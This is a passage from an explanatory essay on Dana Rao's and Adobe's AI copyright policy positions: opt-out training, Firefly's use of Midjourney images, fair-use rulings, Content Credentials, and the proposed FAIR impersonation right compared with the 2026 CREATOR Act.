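The case for opting out is mostly practical. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said its model had used two billion images, and nobody could negotiate with the owners of all of them. Artists had asked the company to exclude 160 million images, and it was working those requests into its next models. Harleston replied that music services already take in millions of licensed songs every week. But record companies keep track of who owns those songs, and there is no equivalent for most pictures on the web.

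An opt-out rule lets companies train AI on the work of everyone who does nothing, and most of them have never heard of the rule. That seems to me a stronger point than any of Rao's replies, at least for pictures that companies had already used.

### AI-generated images in Firefly

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that some of Firefly's training images had come from AI generators, including Midjourney. Adobe Stock had formally accepted AI-generated images since late 2022, and Adobe included them in the training data. Adobe said they made up about 5% of the training images, according to *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), The Star's reprint of the report. If the training set was about the size of Adobe Stock in 2023, roughly 300 million items, 5% would be about 15 million images.

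Adobe had told contributors about this in online discussion groups, but had not made it clear to the public. In June 2023 an employee wrote in one group that the commercial version would leave out AI-generated content. Adobe then decided to include it, and a colleague wrote that it "enhances our dataset training model". Staff disagreed about whether this was ethical. Adobe replied publicly that every Stock image, AI-generated or not, goes through moderation to remove trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

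Under Rao's reading of copyright, Adobe could train Firefly on Midjourney images. If a Midjourney picture is a new image and copies nothing, the person who submitted it can license it to Adobe. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, also thought the practice probably made Firefly no less safe for commercial use, but she said it undermined the claim that Firefly was different from its competitors. If Midjourney had taken an artist's work from the web, that work could have influenced Firefly too, without her permission or any payment to her.

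Contributors' AI-generated images still counted towards the September 2026 bonus. Adobe now says that training AI on web content without permission is unfair to creators, a firmer position than Rao took in 2023.

### What the courts have decided

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence presented, but said that such copying will often be illegal because a flood of AI-generated work could ruin the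 market for the originals.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule, reached the opposite conclusion. It held that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had not made fair use of summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service when it used them to train a legal search tool. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that ROSS had wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the material for a highly similar purpose. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

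Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for a group that represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use. The next big test is the combined litigation against OpenAI.

Rao's view that training is usually transformative has done fairly well so far. But he mostly left the effect on the market for the original out of his fair-use argument. The *Kadrey* judge saw the danger there, and Ortiz had based much of her case on it.

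### How a Content Credential works

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 to promote Content Credentials, signed metadata that records a file's creator, the tools used and any edits. A separate body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the open technical standard. Rao compared the credential to a nutrition label.

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera records the time, the device and, if she wants, her name. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image data that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture. It signs both with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

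She opens the picture in Photoshop and uses AI to remove a lamp post. If she has turned Content Credentials on, Photoshop adds a second record when she exports the file. This record lists the edit and the use of AI, refers to the camera's record, and has its own hash and signature. Adobe automatically attaches a label to pictures made entirely in Firefly.

When she uploads the file to a news site that supports the standard, the site's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate. If these checks pass, a reader can click an icon to see the picture's history. If someone has changed the image without signing a new record, the check fails.

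A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture isn't misleading. Its reliability also depends on the signing device. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Z6III camera to sign an image it had not really taken.

### Where the label gets lost

Rao told the Senate that a credential travels with the content "wherever it goes", but it often disappears when the content is uploaded. Social platforms compress pictures to save space, and many discard the metadata when they do. A screenshot creates a new file with no history, and anyone who wants to deceive people can delete the record. Viewers can therefore conclude almost nothing from a missing label. An invisible watermark can help a platform find the lost record in a database, but only if the platform looks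 for it.

Rao asked Congress to require platforms to preserve and display the labels they receive. The CAI had about 1,500 members when he testified and now has more than 5,000, and Adobe names Meta and LinkedIn as sites that display credentials. But membership is a poor measure of what viewers see. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

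The "Do Not Train" tag is part of the same metadata, so it gets lost in the same places. It also works only if the company collecting the images cooperates. Rao told Senator Chris Coons that Congress could require platforms to carry the tag, but he described obeying it as voluntary. If he was right that training is usually fair use, a company that ignored the tag would usually break no copyright law, so forcing companies to obey it would take a further law.

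Governments have since moved towards the labelling rules Rao wanted. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output in a form that software can detect. A California law passed in 2025 comes closest to Rao's request. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it. Congress has not passed the national rule he asked for.

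### Regulating uses or models

Rao wanted the government to regulate AI according to its use. In his written answers to Tillis, he said the law should focus on high-risk systems, such as those that make decisions about health, employment, housing or finance. He opposed creating a separate category for "general purpose" AI that would apply the same standards to every use. The same model might write a birthday card or rank job applicants, but only the ranking can affect whether someone gets a job. Strict rules for both uses would slow down harmless products and, he argued, threaten American leadership.

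The main objection to regulating only the use of AI is that some problems begin in the model, before anyone chooses a use. A hospital or employer that buys access to a model usually can't inspect its training data or repair a flaw in it, while the developer can do both. Regulating only the use puts the duty on the customer, who is less able to carry it out, and hundreds of customers may each have to deal with the same defect. Some dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, also fall outside any use a company would declare to a regulator.

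Rao's approach works better for harms that depend on the setting, like a biased hiring decision, than for these harms. He himself made an exception for provenance rules, which he wanted to cover everyone who makes, uses or distributes content, whatever the risk.

The EU regulates general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses, and its rules for those models required Adobe (2025) to publish a summary of the training data for Firefly Image Model 5. The company reported using more than a billion images from licensed collections, openly licensed datasets and its own AI models, and said it had not crawled the web. The summary describes types of data but names few sources, so Ortiz could not learn from it whether her pictures were used. Rao had recommended about this much disclosure to Tillis.

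## The proposed right against AI impersonation

Rao thought that companies could usually train AI on artists' work without asking, but he wanted artists to be able to sue people who used AI to imitate them for money. On 12 July 2023, the day he testified in the Senate, he told Axios (2023) that Adobe wanted Congress to pass such a law. The idea came from talking to creators who used Adobe's products. He said lawmakers had reacted fairly well and that the details would take months to work out. In his written answers after the hearing, Rao called it the federal anti-impersonation right, or FAIR. He developed the idea that September in a blog post, Adobe's *The FAIR Act* (2023). Despite the post's title, FAIR was still a proposal, not a bill.

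### What copyright leaves out

Copyright protects particular works, not the style they share. Suppose an illustrator has spent ten years drawing foxes in ink, with long blue shadows and a red scarf in every picture. A seller types her name into an image model, asks for foxes in her style, and makes a $6,000 profit selling prints of 20 of the results.

To win a copyright case against him, she would have to show that one of his prints copies what is original in one of her pictures. If the model has put her shadows and scarves into scenes she never drew, she will probably fail. She could sue the model's developer for training on her pictures, but US courts haven't settled whether that is fair use.

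The seller's advertising might give the illustrator another claim. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people sue over commercial use of their name or likeness. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Karla Ortiz and other artists argued that Stability AI had used their names to advertise its model's ability to copy their styles, according to The Fashion Law. But the seller can avoid most of this risk by leaving the illustrator's name out of his listings.

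Rao argued that the gap had mattered little before AI because copying a style closely took a lot of skill and time (Meyer, 2023, *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*).

### How the right would work

FAIR would cover only imitation made with an AI tool. A painter who copied the same foxes by hand and sold them would owe nothing under it, because Rao's concern was how fast and easy imitation had become. That concern is a better reason to restrict imitation in large quantities than to restrict the sale of a single picture.

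The imitator must also have meant to impersonate the artist. In his September post, Rao contrasted people who type an artist's name into a prompt and pass off the output for money with those who explore a style, build on it and sell the results under their own names. He wanted to leave the second group alone. According to McKay, in *Adobe Proposes New FAIR Act to Protect Artists in Age of AI*, accidental similarity would not count, nor would a picture by somebody who didn't know the artist's work.

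The use must be commercial, so the seller's prints qualify but a poster for his own bedroom doesn't.

Normally the illustrator would have to prove how much money she had lost by showing that some of the impersonator's buyers would otherwise have bought from her. Rao wanted statutory damages, which are sums the law sets in advance, so that she wouldn't have to prove her losses. He did not suggest an amount in his Senate papers.

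The illustrator would sue the seller, not the company that made the model. Rao told Senator Tillis that the company's liability was typically governed by its contract with the user. Such a contract can protect the seller, as Adobe's indemnity protects some of its customers, but the illustrator isn't a party to it and gets nothing from it.

On these facts she would have a good case, and she would not need to show that the developer had trained on her pictures. According to MediaPost's *Adobe Proposes Anti-Impersonation Law Based On AI, Expands Access To Firefly*, Rao said at the hearing that an artist may never know whether a developer has done so.

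Rao was less definite about likeness. In his written testimony, he suggested a separate federal right of publicity for it, but he told Axios the same day that one right would cover both style and likeness. He repeated that position in September.

### Arguments against it

Artists have always borrowed from one another, and it is hard to say where a style begins. In *Copping My Style*, a critique of a later, similar bill, Smith (2026) gives an example from music. Marvin Gaye's estate went to court over "Blurred Lines", which copied the general style of one of his songs but not its melody. Smith says musicians now credit other artists as co-writers in advance in case a song sounds too similar to theirs.

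Rao replied with the intent requirement, and said in *Why AI?* (2023) that the right should preserve "the ability to evolve and innovate style". Intent settles the clear cases, but an illustrator might put another artist's name in a prompt, repaint half the picture and sell it under her own name. She has both typed the name and built on the style, so she fits both of Rao's examples, which lead to opposite results. A court would also have to define the artist's style, because typing a name doesn't guarantee that the model imitated it well.

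Proving intent is hard because the best evidence is the prompt, which the artist can't see. McKay warned that artists might never meet the burden of proof unless AI companies stored everybody's prompts, which would be bad for privacy. This seems a little too pessimistic. Once the illustrator sues, the court can order the seller to hand over what he has, and some sellers will advertise the imitation to help sales. But a seller who deletes his prompts would be much harder to catch.

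FAIR also does not cover training, so it would not give Ortiz (2023) the consent rule she wanted. Under FAIR, a developer could train on all her pictures and charge customers for the model without owing her anything. Rao relied on his voluntary "Do Not Train" tag for training. He told Tillis that a right against impersonation would most directly address the harm AI imitators cause.

But artists can lose work without anyone imitating them. A magazine that used to commission the fox illustrator can instead use a model to generate a good enough picture of a fox in the snow. She would have no claim under FAIR, even if the model was trained partly on her drawings. Ortiz's consent rule would at least have required her permission before the training started, and perhaps earned her a fee.

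Meyer noted that targeting the impersonator rather than the tool's vendor would benefit Adobe and its peers. There is still a decent argument for this approach, since an image model has many lawful uses and the seller chose the illustrator's name. But developers can make imitation harder, as Stability AI reportedly did with the second version of Stable Diffusion in November 2022, and FAIR would give them little reason to do so. The seller may also be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A judgment against a seller with $6,000 isn't worth much, like a fee award against a patent troll's shell company.

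Adobe also had a commercial interest in the right. Smith presumed that the company saw a business in licensing artists' styles, but noted that it did not say so explicitly. Rao had been more open in his written testimony in 2023. He described a service in which people would pay to make pictures in a participating artist's style, and said Adobe was already testing a model for it with creators. Few people would pay for a style they could legally copy for free, so the right would make the service more valuable. It would also bring artists income, so their interest overlaps with Adobe's here.

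### Bills on voice and likeness

Congress has made more progress on protecting voices and faces, which are easier to define than a style because each belongs to an identifiable person. Matthew Sag, the law professor who testified alongside Rao, had supported a national right of publicity covering both.

Representative Darrell Issa introduced the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act in December 2024. Adobe (2024) welcomed it in a post about protecting artists' styles, although the bill covers likeness and voice. Axios' *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, an article Adobe paid for, said that the company supported the bill and also wanted a broader right that covered style.

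The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Neither bill would help the fox illustrator, because the seller didn't copy her face or voice.

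### The CREATOR Act

On 2 June 2026 Representative Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, introduced the CREATOR Act with two Democrats, Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee. The bill, which Adobe championed, would let visual artists sue over AI imitations of their style, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*. The table compares Rao's proposal with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026).

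| | FAIR right | CREATOR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Artists' style and, in most versions, likeness | Style in still images only |
| AI's part | An AI tool made the imitation | AI generated all or a material part of the picture |
| Intent | Deliberate impersonation | Deliberate imitation, and knowledge that the picture meets the bill's definition |
| Effect | No separate test | Likely to mislead a reasonable viewer or affect the artist's market |
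| Use | Commercial | Commercial use or public distribution |
| Statutory damages | Yes, no amount given | $10,000 to $150,000 per work |
| Toolmakers | Left to contract | Liable if they build and advertise a tool for imitation |
| After the artist's death | Not addressed | 10 years, renewable up to 50 |

The bill goes further than Rao did on who can be sued. A company that built and advertised an app for drawing like the fox illustrator would be liable along with its customers. The maker of a general-purpose model would not be liable unless it had both configured the model to imitate a specific artist and advertised that ability, so a product like Firefly would carry little legal risk.

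Websites that host users' pictures would have to remove an imitation promptly after the artist sent a valid notice. The user who posted it could object under penalty of perjury, and the site could restore the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless the artist went to court. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice would owe at least $5,000 plus the other side's losses and legal fees. This may be the most useful part of the bill for the illustrator, because she could get the prints taken down without finding the seller.

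To win damages from him under the bill, she would have to prove more than Rao's outline would require. She would need to identify visual elements that appear consistently in her published work and that the public associates with her, then show that his prints combine them. An artist who has a small following or changes style every few years might be unable to prove this. The bill sets up no register of styles. Van Duyne told Axios that an ordinary observer could tell when somebody was being imitated. Clarke thought an independent arbitrator should assess artists' claims, but the bill does not provide for one.

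The bill makes intent somewhat easier to prove. A prompt that names the artist or refers to her work counts as evidence, and so does advertising the result as an imitation. A prompt that leaves out her name can still identify her if it expressly describes one of her distinctive traits. But the bill also requires that the seller knew the prints met the legal definition or deliberately avoided finding out.

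The artist need not show that anyone mistook his prints for hers. An effect on her market is enough, so a label saying "not by the artist" might not protect him. This goes beyond the passing off in Rao's September example, though it fits the direct economic competition Rao had described to the Senate.

Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* said that the bill targets commercial impersonation and does not restrict fan work. The bill's text is less clear, because it makes "publicly distributing" an imitation a ground for liability and defines public distribution to include posting a picture online "whether for sale or otherwise". The exclusions cover parody, criticism, teaching and news, but don't mention fan work. Statutory damages require commercial exploitation, so a fan who posted a free picture would mainly risk an injunction and a claim for the artist's actual losses,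 whereas Rao's version would not have made that fan liable.

The seller is much worse off. At the minimum of $10,000 per work, he would owe $200,000 for 20 prints, against his profit of $6,000. If the court found that he wilfully targeted the illustrator, he would owe $1 million to $3 million. Sums like these would help her find a lawyer, but they would also frighten defendants who had done nothing wrong into settling.

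Artists can also assign the right, so a company could buy the rights to many artists' styles and make money by sending demand letters, much as patent trolls do with patents. Smith worried about something similar. The requirement to prove deliberate imitation would stop the weakest cases, but apart from the penalty for false notices, the bill does not make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. Making losing plaintiffs pay was the first remedy Rao asked for in 2013, when Adobe was receiving demand letters over patents.

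The bill is close to Rao's position on training. It bars suits based solely on how a company trained its model, and The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* noted that it does not stop training without consent. Under the bill, a model's ability to produce something like an artist's work is also not by itself evidence that the developer trained on that work. The wording does not limit this rule to suits under the bill, so a developer could try to use it against artists like Ortiz in a copyright case, even though another clause preserves existing copyright protection.

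Rao had left Adobe 21 months before the bill appeared. Rep. Beth Van Duyne's office traced the bill to artists she and Clarke had met through the Congressional Creators Caucus, which they founded. The bill's supporters include the Graphic Artists Guild and BSA, a software industry group whose board Rao once chaired. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Adobe's post mentions Rao or FAIR. His proposal probably had some influence, since Adobe had been arguing for a right of this kind since 2023, but there is no direct evidence that he was involved in the bill.

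The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *CREATOR Act* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Burgess Owens, a Republican, joined as cosponsors on 23 June, and PolicyRisk (2026) lists no roll-call votes. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect voice and likeness and to leave the training question to the courts, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). Giella's survey of pending bills, published on 26 November, does not mention the CREATOR Act. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
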